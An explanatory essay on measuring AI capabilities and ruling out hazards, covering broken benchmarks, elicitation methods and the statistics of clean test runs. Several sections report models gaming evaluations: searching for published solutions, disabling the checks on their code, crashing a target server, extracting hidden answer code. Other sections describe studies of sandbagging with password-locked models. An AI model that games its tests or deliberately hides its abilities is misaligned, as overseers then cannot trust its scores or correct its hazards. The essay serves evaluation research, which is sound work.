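OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through luck, memory, weak tests or unusually good guessing.

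### Cheating and human help

A model can also cheat during the test itself. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe searching test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, for two kinds of cheating. Some models had looked up the answers, for example by searching the internet for a published solution to a hacking exercise. Others had exploited the scoring, for example by disabling the checks meant to test their code.

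On most of the benchmarks that Hamin and Edelman list, models succeeded by cheating in less than 1% of the records. On an internal hacking benchmark, the share was at least 4.8%, because models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These runs show that a model can knock a server offline, but not that it can exploit that flaw. A false success on one task can therefore be evidence of a different ability, which may be more worrying than the one being tested.

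Evaluators can measure cheating by giving models tasks that cannot be solved honestly, so that every pass is false. According to NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. Coding scores may therefore become less trustworthy as models improve, unless evaluators get better at detecting cheating.

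Hidden human help can also inflate a result. The bacteriophage researchers used expert knowledge, specially trained models, computer filtering and extensive laboratory work to find their 16 viable viruses. Summarising this as "AI can make a virus" would credit the model with the whole team's work. The same problem arises if a programmer steers a coding model away from a mistake, or a bookkeeper picks the best of five ledgers. The result is still valid if the claim includes the help. The bookkeeper's choice, for instance, shows that the model can produce a good ledger when somebody competent selects from five attempts.

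The table shows which way each fault pushes the result.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Conclusion it wrongly supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the answers in training | Inflates it | The ability is present |
| The tests accept incomplete work | Inflates it | The ability is present |
| Nobody notices cheating or human help | Inflates it | The ability is present |
| The tests reject correct work | Deflates it | The ability is absent |
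| The instructions omit something the tests require | Deflates it | The ability is absent |

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how difficult a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR summarises this as a time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance at a task that takes an expert two hours, although the model may finish much sooner.

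GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. When METR discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because some of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

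Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheats has a problem. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, because the run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software work that it didn't do. Discarding it could leave a set of tasks that is too easy, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Its test suite is unreliable above 16 hours in any case, so the 270-hour figure is mainly evidence that the measurement had failed.

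METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR's own measurement couldn't show that these abilities were absent, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

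### Once, reliably and usefully

A model that can do something once may still fail too often to be relied on. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success (95% interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes; METR, 2026). At 80% success, the horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon by a factor of nearly 11. For the earlier models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, the factor was only about five.

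Part of this gap may come from METR's fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be roughly 3 hours and its 80% horizon roughly 54 minutes, and the ratio between them would fall from 11 to about 3.5. The model would still be much less dependable on long tasks than the 50% figure suggests.

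The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. A standard logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two published horizons gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. I wouldn't trust that number, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that estimating them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A claim of 99% reliability, like the seller's promise of 95 correct folders in 100, limits the failure rate, so it is as hard to support as an absence claim. One verified success is almost no evidence for it. Even six successes in six runs, the number of runs METR does per task, are weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of producing them. Some industries require far lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,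 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Two common ways of scoring repeated attempts give very different impressions of the same model. One, called pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the other, pass^k, counts it only if all k succeed. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

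pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of five independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is about 97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 3%. Pass@5 is suitable for showing that the model can do the task, while pass^5 is closer to what someone who will rely on it five times needs.

An average success rate can also hide which tasks a model does reliably. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always solved could rely on it for those. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.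 They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks and found that models often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. Their tests covered a narrow range of tasks and used one setup per benchmark, so other setups might give different results.

A model doesn't have to be reliable to be useful, provided that somebody can check its work cheaply. Suppose a ledger takes a bookkeeper an hour to prepare by hand and ten minutes to check. If the model is right half the time and the bookkeeper redoes every bad ledger, the average time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, a saving of 20. More generally, if h is the time needed to do the work by hand and c is the time needed to check it, the model saves time when

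p > c ÷ h

This assumes that running the model takes none of the bookkeeper's time and that checking catches every error. If checking takes 55 minutes, even a model that is right 90% of the time slows the work. If nobody checks, the errors go uncorrected. This is why Rabanser and colleagues say an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

The same formula works against the developer of a hacking model, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked and may lose very little if it fails. A success rate too low for a bookkeeping product could therefore be high enough for a criminal.

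Real work also involves more than a benchmark measures. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Showing that a model helps a firm's bookkeepers requires a trial that compares their work with and without it.

### Who gains from searching further

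A developer advertising an ability has a strong incentive to find the best setup, because more work on the prompt or tools may turn a failure into a success. Buyers also benefit from this search, as long as the developer discloses the setup and doesn't present its best result as typical.

A developer reporting that a hazard is absent may gain by stopping its tests early, because a shorter test costs less and is more likely to miss the hazard. Suppose a model breaks into a server in one attempt out of 200 on average. A developer that runs 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-in, while one that runs 1,000 has less than a 1% chance.

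The incentives also affect which results people scrutinise. OpenAI ran o3 on each SWE-bench problem 64 times and had engineers examine the problems it kept failing. A developer has a commercial reason to find out whether a flawed test caused such failures. It has less reason to check when its model fails a hacking test, even though a scoring program that rejects working attacks would hide a real hazard.

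Developers don't always follow these incentives. OpenAI's audits also undermined high scores that its own models had earned, and it built the new hacking test that helped move Astra into its "Critical" category. A developer that misses a hazard may later face lawsuits, new regulation or damage to its own systems. But those consequences are uncertain and may be years away, while an unfavourable test result can delay a release now. Setting the number of trials and the budget before seeing any results would keep a developer from ending the tests early because no hazard has appeared yet, though the budget could still be too small.

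## Trying hard enough for a failure to count

Suppose the developer of the hacking model fixes the number of trials in advance, runs all 500 attempts on the practice server and sees no break-in. If the model refused to try in most of them, the developer has mainly measured how often it refuses. The developer therefore has to make a competent effort to get the model to break in, and then check that the same effort works on a model known to be capable.

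*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt it is given. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a tester may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out.

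### From a refusal to a serious attempt

The developer starts by removing refusals, using a version of the model without safety training or training the refusals away. This may not be enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to comply with harmful requests, and refusals soon fell almost to zero. But scores on most of their ability tests went down, even for models whose abilities the researchers had deliberately hidden.

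Next, the developer supplies tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. With it, the model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when given several.

The developer also varies the prompts and repeats each one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compares two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 difficult mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run but eight altogether, so each run missed two that the other solved. Some of the difference may come from the setup, since one run used the web app and the other Epoch's own software. Either way, a hacker with hours to spend would try more than once, so the tester should too. Each attempt also needs at least as much time and computing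 as the attacker described in the claim would have, which for this developer was 24 hours and $1,000.

Finally, the developer can fine-tune the model on solved hacking exercises. This adds a safety margin, because if even the fine-tuned model fails, ordinary users, who can only type prompts, will probably fail too. A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model a skill it didn't already have.

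How hard the developer has to try depends on the actor named in the claim. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities.

| Actor named in the claim | What the tester should at least try |
|---|---|
| Untrained user of the public service | Many prompts, including published tricks for getting past refusals, with the safeguards on |
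| Professional hacker using the public service | The same, plus custom tools and an expert who corrects the model's mistakes |
| Thief with a copy of the model | Safeguards off, fine-tuning, and as much computing as the thief could afford |
| The model acting on its own | Every approach the model might find for itself, which nobody can list |

Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by fine-tuning the model or using a version without safety training. They lose most of that advantage if someone publishes or steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, partly because information about what states can do is classified.

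The seller of the bookkeeping model can stop at the first setup that works. If none works, the seller has no product to advertise, but ending the search too soon puts nobody in danger.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn by playing, without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% under one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% under another. Buntz (2026) reported both scores on 3 September in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

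Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
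|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The Standard harness limited Astra's score. With better memory, Astra scored 98% even at low effort. A tester who had only the Standard harness would naturally have concluded that Astra was close to its limit, because each increase in effort added less than the one before (21 points, then 16, then 4.5, then 3.4). The better runs also cost less, so a large computing bill doesn't prove that a tester has drawn out a model's full ability.

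OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. The company was puzzled by the low scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same pattern. If the 13.3% had been a score on a hacking test, it might not have puzzled anyone.

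ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter result matters more for a claim that a model lacks a hazardous behaviour, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and an attacker would have them too.

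### A stopping rule on unsolved problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures, all unsolved as of August 2026, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give each model one attempt per problem, which ends when the model produces a valid proof, spends $300 or uses up 72 hours. Under these limits, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

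Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts. These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved the original two problems every time. It solved one of the others in two of four attempts and the remaining two in one of three attempts each. These extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the official $300 limit would have cut every one of them short.

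Astra might well have solved more than five problems with more attempts. Epoch ran it on most of the other 63 only two to five times each. If Astra had a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its first three attempts would all fail about 30% of the time.

Some failures may also reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem with an ordinary proof of 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

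According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. At least 12 of the problems Astra failed to solve were therefore solvable. That doesn't show that Astra could have solved them, since OpenAI used another model.

Because of the stopping rule, the score of 2 of 68 measures what Astra achieves in one attempt at $300 per problem. Epoch reports the other three solutions but leaves them out of the score. If it counted them, a company that wanted a high score could keep paying until it got one.

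A later success can refute a broad claim of absence even if it falls outside the rule. Astra solved the problem for $617, which refuted the claim "Astra cannot solve this problem". The claim "Astra cannot solve it for $300" may still be true, so the claim has to include the budget.

Kaur recommends that, before deciding whether to release a model, developers publish their plans, including the harms they will test for, how they will sample and what result would count as passing. The developer of the hacking model could commit to making 25 attempts with each of 20 approaches devised by experts. That is still 500 attempts, but they cover far more than one prompt repeated 500 times.

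### Checking the method on a model with a hidden ability

Even with a careful plan, failures alone don't show whether the elicitation was good enough. A positive control does, because the tester already knows that the model has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such controls by fine-tuning models to answer as a strong model would when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

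A simple measure of success is the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked and 85% with the password, a method that raises its score to 79% has recovered 54 of the 60 missing points, or 90%.

Greenblatt's team used passwords to lock models' abilities in programming, mathematics, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. When a task required a long written answer, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries so little information. For explaining errors, fine-tuning never raised the score to the level the models reached with the password. Poor examples also limited the models' performance, however many the researchers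 used.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones, recovered most of the programming ability. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model then produced almost no correct answers to reward.

A real model might also underperform deliberately to hide a dangerous ability, and researchers designed later experiments on locked models with this possibility in mind. In Taylor and colleagues' study, one team trained five models, some of which hid an ability, and another team examined them without knowing which ones did. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in every model that had been hiding its ability.

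Training a model on demonstrations from one task did not always bring out a hidden skill at another. One model, Oak, hid only its skill at a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not bring out that skill. Another, Cedar, hid its abilities more broadly, and training it on a single science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17%. A tester who trains only on harmless tasks could therefore bring out one model's hidden hacking ability and miss another's. These results come from only two models, both built from the same version of Meta's Llama.

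Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models as well, which made it hard for the examining team to tell which models were hiding something. This isn't a problem for a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, because an improvement for any reason means the earlier score was too low.

Another approach is to edit the model's internal activity while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded the activity of locked models when they answered honestly and when they held back, and found the direction in which the two differed. They set the activity along that direction to the value it had during honest answers. On 11 models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability to answer multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. Doing the same along a random direction recovered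 almost nothing, so the improvement didn't come from disturbing the model in general. Adding random noise to the model's weights, which others had proposed, failed on all 11.

These recovery rates are probably higher than a tester could expect with an unfamiliar model. Le and colleagues gave the 11 models the password to make their honest recordings, and a tester facing an unknown lock wouldn't have it. The edit also recovered only 44% in one model that another team had locked, and it failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their internal activity again at every step.

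*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on locked versions of the model Mistral and introduces a new way of editing the model. The results depend heavily on whether the method matches the lock. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Base" and "instruct" are Mistral before and after training to follow instructions.

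| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| The new editing method | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

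Five examples in the prompt unlocked the password-locked base model far better than fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning worked better on the circuit-broken base model. Fine-tuning results for the password-locked base model also varied widely, with a spread of 17 points across five trials, so one unlucky trial could be mistaken for proof that the ability was missing. A tester who doesn't know how a model might be hiding an ability should try several methods and report the highest score.

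All of these locks are artificial, and natural ones may be harder to open. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models with the lock in place from the start instead of adding it afterwards, and those models needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A 95% recovery rate on locked models is therefore good evidence that a method works against that kind of lock, but weaker evidence that it would work on a model whose reasons for failing are unknown.

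### How much one failure is worth

Besides the detection rate on positive controls, a tester needs to know how often the test produces an apparently harmful result from a safe model. In Kaur's example, a test produces such a result from 90% of hazardous models and 10% of safe ones. This might happen with a safe model because the scoring program counts a crashed server as a break-in, or because a grader is impressed by an attack plan that would never work. As in the earlier example with the same rates, a failure to produce a harmful result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9.

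Suppose a second test succeeds on 90% of hazardous models and 85% of safe ones. It fails on 10% of the hazardous models and 15% of the safe ones, so the ratio for one failure is only 2/3. Five independent failures give a ratio of (2/3)^5, or about 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than a single failure of the first test.

Kaur expresses the comparison in bits. One bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is hazardous, two bits quarter them, and so on. If q₁ is the test's success rate on hazardous models and q₀ its success rate on safe ones, then n independent failures provide

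bits = n × log₂[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

| Success on hazardous models | Success on safe models | Failures | Odds of a hazard divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 0 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the point and did not measure them. All three tests have an "attack success rate" of 90% on hazardous models, the figure researchers often report for an attack method. That figure alone can't show what a failure means, because it leaves out how often the attack appears to work on safe models. The regulator who wanted a likelihood ratio of 0.01 would need three failures of the first test or 12 of the second, and no number of failures of the third would be enough.

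A test for useful ability can have the reverse problem. If 90% of good bookkeeping models pass and so do 85% of bad ones, a pass raises the odds that a model is good by only about 6%. The buyer can fix this by checking the ledgers more strictly, so that more of the bad models fail.

It also matters what counts as one failure. By Kaur's count, an expert who tries 100 prompts, using each answer to decide what to try next, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start afresh with a different expert or random seed, carrying nothing over from the first. If one hacker had steered all 500 attempts on the practice server, learning from each, they would count as one failed campaign. That campaign could still be strong evidence if such campaigns usually succeed against capable models and rarely seem to succeed against others.

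Testers estimate the detection rate for hazardous models from positive controls, so the estimate is uncertain when there are few controls. If a test detects 18 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With false alarms on 10% of safe models, a failure to find the hazard provides about 1.5 bits of evidence if the detection rate is 68%, instead of 3.17 bits if it is 90%. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires models that really are safe. A tester who can't estimate it can assume the highest believable value, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

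### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can never set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full ability, and further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100%. They add that a model that can do only parts of a dangerous task might learn the missing parts from material available during the task.

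They are right if the claim is that nobody could ever get the model to do something. Kaur agrees, because failures barely change the odds when the alternative is that some procedure, however rare, would work. But the developer of the hacking model made a much narrower claim, covering only an untrained user with a limited budget over six months. A tester can imitate that user, add some advantages, and measure how often the same effort succeeds with models that have the ability. If the effort usually succeeds with those models and rarely raises a false alarm, its failure with the model being tested is real evidence for the narrower claim.

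Positive controls might have exposed the problem with GPT-4 Turbo. A human expert confined to the original setup could well have done badly too, which would have shown the testers that the 5% result partly reflected the setup. But controls can't protect against a scaffold that nobody has invented yet. If a new one appears in the second month, the claim may fail before its six months are up. The measured detection rate doesn't account for that risk.

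A low score after editing a model's internals doesn't set a limit on the model's ability either. Le and colleagues adopt the view that such methods give upper-bound estimates of ability, while prompting gives lower bounds, but their own edits failed on circuit-broken models. An edit may well draw out more than an ordinary user could, and in that sense it bounds what the user can do.

Human misuse depends only on abilities that people can draw out of a model, though Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluators very probably miss some of them. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester found, and testers then have no misuser's budget or skill level to exceed.

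Fine-tuning helps less with such a model because it depends on good examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can provide examples of a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered. Reinforcement learning partly gets around this, since a computer can often check whether a break-in worked even if nobody knows how to do it. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that this works when the model already succeeds occasionally. If the model never tries the unknown attack during training, there is nothing to reward, and its later failures would look the same whether or not it could carry out the attack.

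## What a run of clean trials rules out

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 varied requests for help with cyberattacks and gets no harmful outputs, having already checked that the same requests do produce them from a model known to give them. A model that gives a harmful output to one request in 1,000 would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. The clean run therefore can't show that the rate is zero, but it does rule out rates high enough to make such a run very unlikely.

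### The highest rate that 520 clean outputs leave open

If the model gives a harmful output to a fraction p of requests, and the outputs are independent of one another, the probability that all n come back clean is

P(clean run) = (1 − p)^n

This probability shrinks as p grows. Statisticians conventionally rule out a rate if it would produce a result this favourable less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives:

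upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 520 test requests produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, the system could still produce about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million similar requests after release.

For small p, the bound is close to 3/n because ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. With n = 520, this approximation gives 0.58%.

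James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) repeats one of their examples, in which a contrast agent for medical imaging had caused no adverse reaction in 167 patients. Under the rule, the true reaction rate could still be as high as 1.8%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply the rule to any reported complication rate of zero, provided that there are more than 30 patients.

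Ruling out rarer harms takes proportionally more trials, so showing that a harm occurs in at most one trial in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. The developer who promised that an untrained user could take over a company's network in at most 1 attempt in 1,000 needs 2,995 clean attempts, which could cost about $3 million at up to $1,000 each. The 500 clean attempts on the practice server only show a rate of at most 6 in 1,000. The seller who promised 95 correct ledgers in 100 can reach the same confidence with 59 correct ledgers in a row.

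The 95% confidence in these bounds means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean. This is different from the probability that the rate is below 0.57%, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. A tester who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely ends up 95% sure that the rate is below about 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, puts the limit at about 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting points can conflict in this way, and recommends stating openly what one already knows.

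### From a bound to a release decision

A bound describes what the data allow, but the regulator who counts an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay wanted a likelihood ratio of 0.01. To calculate one, the tester needs a second rate to compare with the first. Kaur compares a harm rate p with half that rate, because safety reports often claim that a new model has halved the rate of harm. The ratio for a clean run is then

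likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]^n

and it falls to 0.01 when n is roughly 9.2/p.

| Harm rate p | Clean trials to rule out p at 95% confidence | Clean trials for a ratio of 0.01 between p and p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million | about 9.2 million |

The numbers in the last column are larger partly because 0.01 is a stricter standard than 5%, and partly because a model with half the harm rate also produces harmful outputs, which makes the two rates hard to tell apart. If the comparison were between 1% and exactly zero, 459 clean trials would be enough. Anyone who quotes a likelihood ratio therefore has to say which two rates it compares.

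AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, the same number as in the example. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is too few for a clean run to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a rate of 1%, so the same test set can be adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

### A clean run against a single harmful output

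One harmful output sounds like stronger evidence than any number of clean ones, but Kaur's comparison between p and p/2 sometimes comes out the other way. For small p and 520 prompts, the two likelihood ratios are approximately

no harmful output: e^(−260p)

one harmful output: 2 × e^(−260p)

The factor of 2 appears because doubling the rate doubles the probability of a harmful output. The other factor is nearly the same in both lines because a run with one harmful output still contains 519 clean ones. The two results are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when 520p equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), which corresponds to a rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence than the run with one harmful output.

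The table gives the effect on the odds that the model has the higher of the two rates.

| Rates compared | No harmful output in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Divides the odds by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Divides by 3.7 | Divides by 1.8 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | Divides by 1.7 | Multiplies by 1.2 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Divides by 1.3 | Multiplies by 1.5 |
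| 0.01% and 0.005% | Divides by 1.03 | Multiplies by 1.9 |

In the first two rows, even one harmful output favours the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 on average, so seeing only one suggests that the rate is lower. The same is true whenever p is above about 0.27%. A clean run therefore outweighs opposing evidence from a single harmful output only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, both results favour the lower rate, so the finding is less striking than it first appears.

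A single harmful output, once someone has reproduced and checked it, establishes that the model can produce it. A clean run is almost no evidence about whether the model can do so if the ability might appear only extremely rarely. Kaur warns against comparing the likelihood ratio for a confirmed harmful output with the ratios in the table, because those concern how often the output occurs rather than whether it is possible.

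Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur assumes its harm rates based on sparse published estimates. The formulas don't depend on those estimates, but any claim that a particular test set is adequate for a particular hazard does. Nobody knows, for instance, whether a given model's rate of serious help with weapons is nearer to 1% or to one in a million.

### Prompts that resemble one another

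All of these calculations treat the 520 prompts as independent. Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction, which Kaur applies, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 3.4, or about 29% of it, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones.

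Putting 153 into the formula for a clean run gives a bound of about 1.9%. This is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes how correlation changes the spread of an average, not the probability of seeing zero events. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies between groups. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. Both bounds are at least double the original 0.57%.

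If all 25 versions of a request always gave the same result, the developer would in effect have run only 21 trials, and the bound would be about 13%. Lowering it would take new kinds of request, not a thousand more rewordings of those 21, which is another reason to have several experts devise different approaches. The seller of the bookkeeping model has the same problem if the 59 ledgers all come from one company with unusually tidy invoices.

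### Stopping early and testing for several hazards

A test that allows no harmful outputs will also fail many acceptable models. If the limit is 0.57% and a model's true rate is 0.1%, the model has about a 41% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 520 trials. The developer could instead plan about 825 trials and allow one harmful output, which gives the same 0.57% bound. But the developer has to plan this before testing starts. Adding 305 trials only after seeing a harmful output gives the model a second chance to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

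*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's true rate is below a chosen threshold. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the evaluator stop early while still controlling the error rate. The evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses one of two limits fixed in advance. Crossing the lower limit supports absence, and crossing the upper one supports presence.

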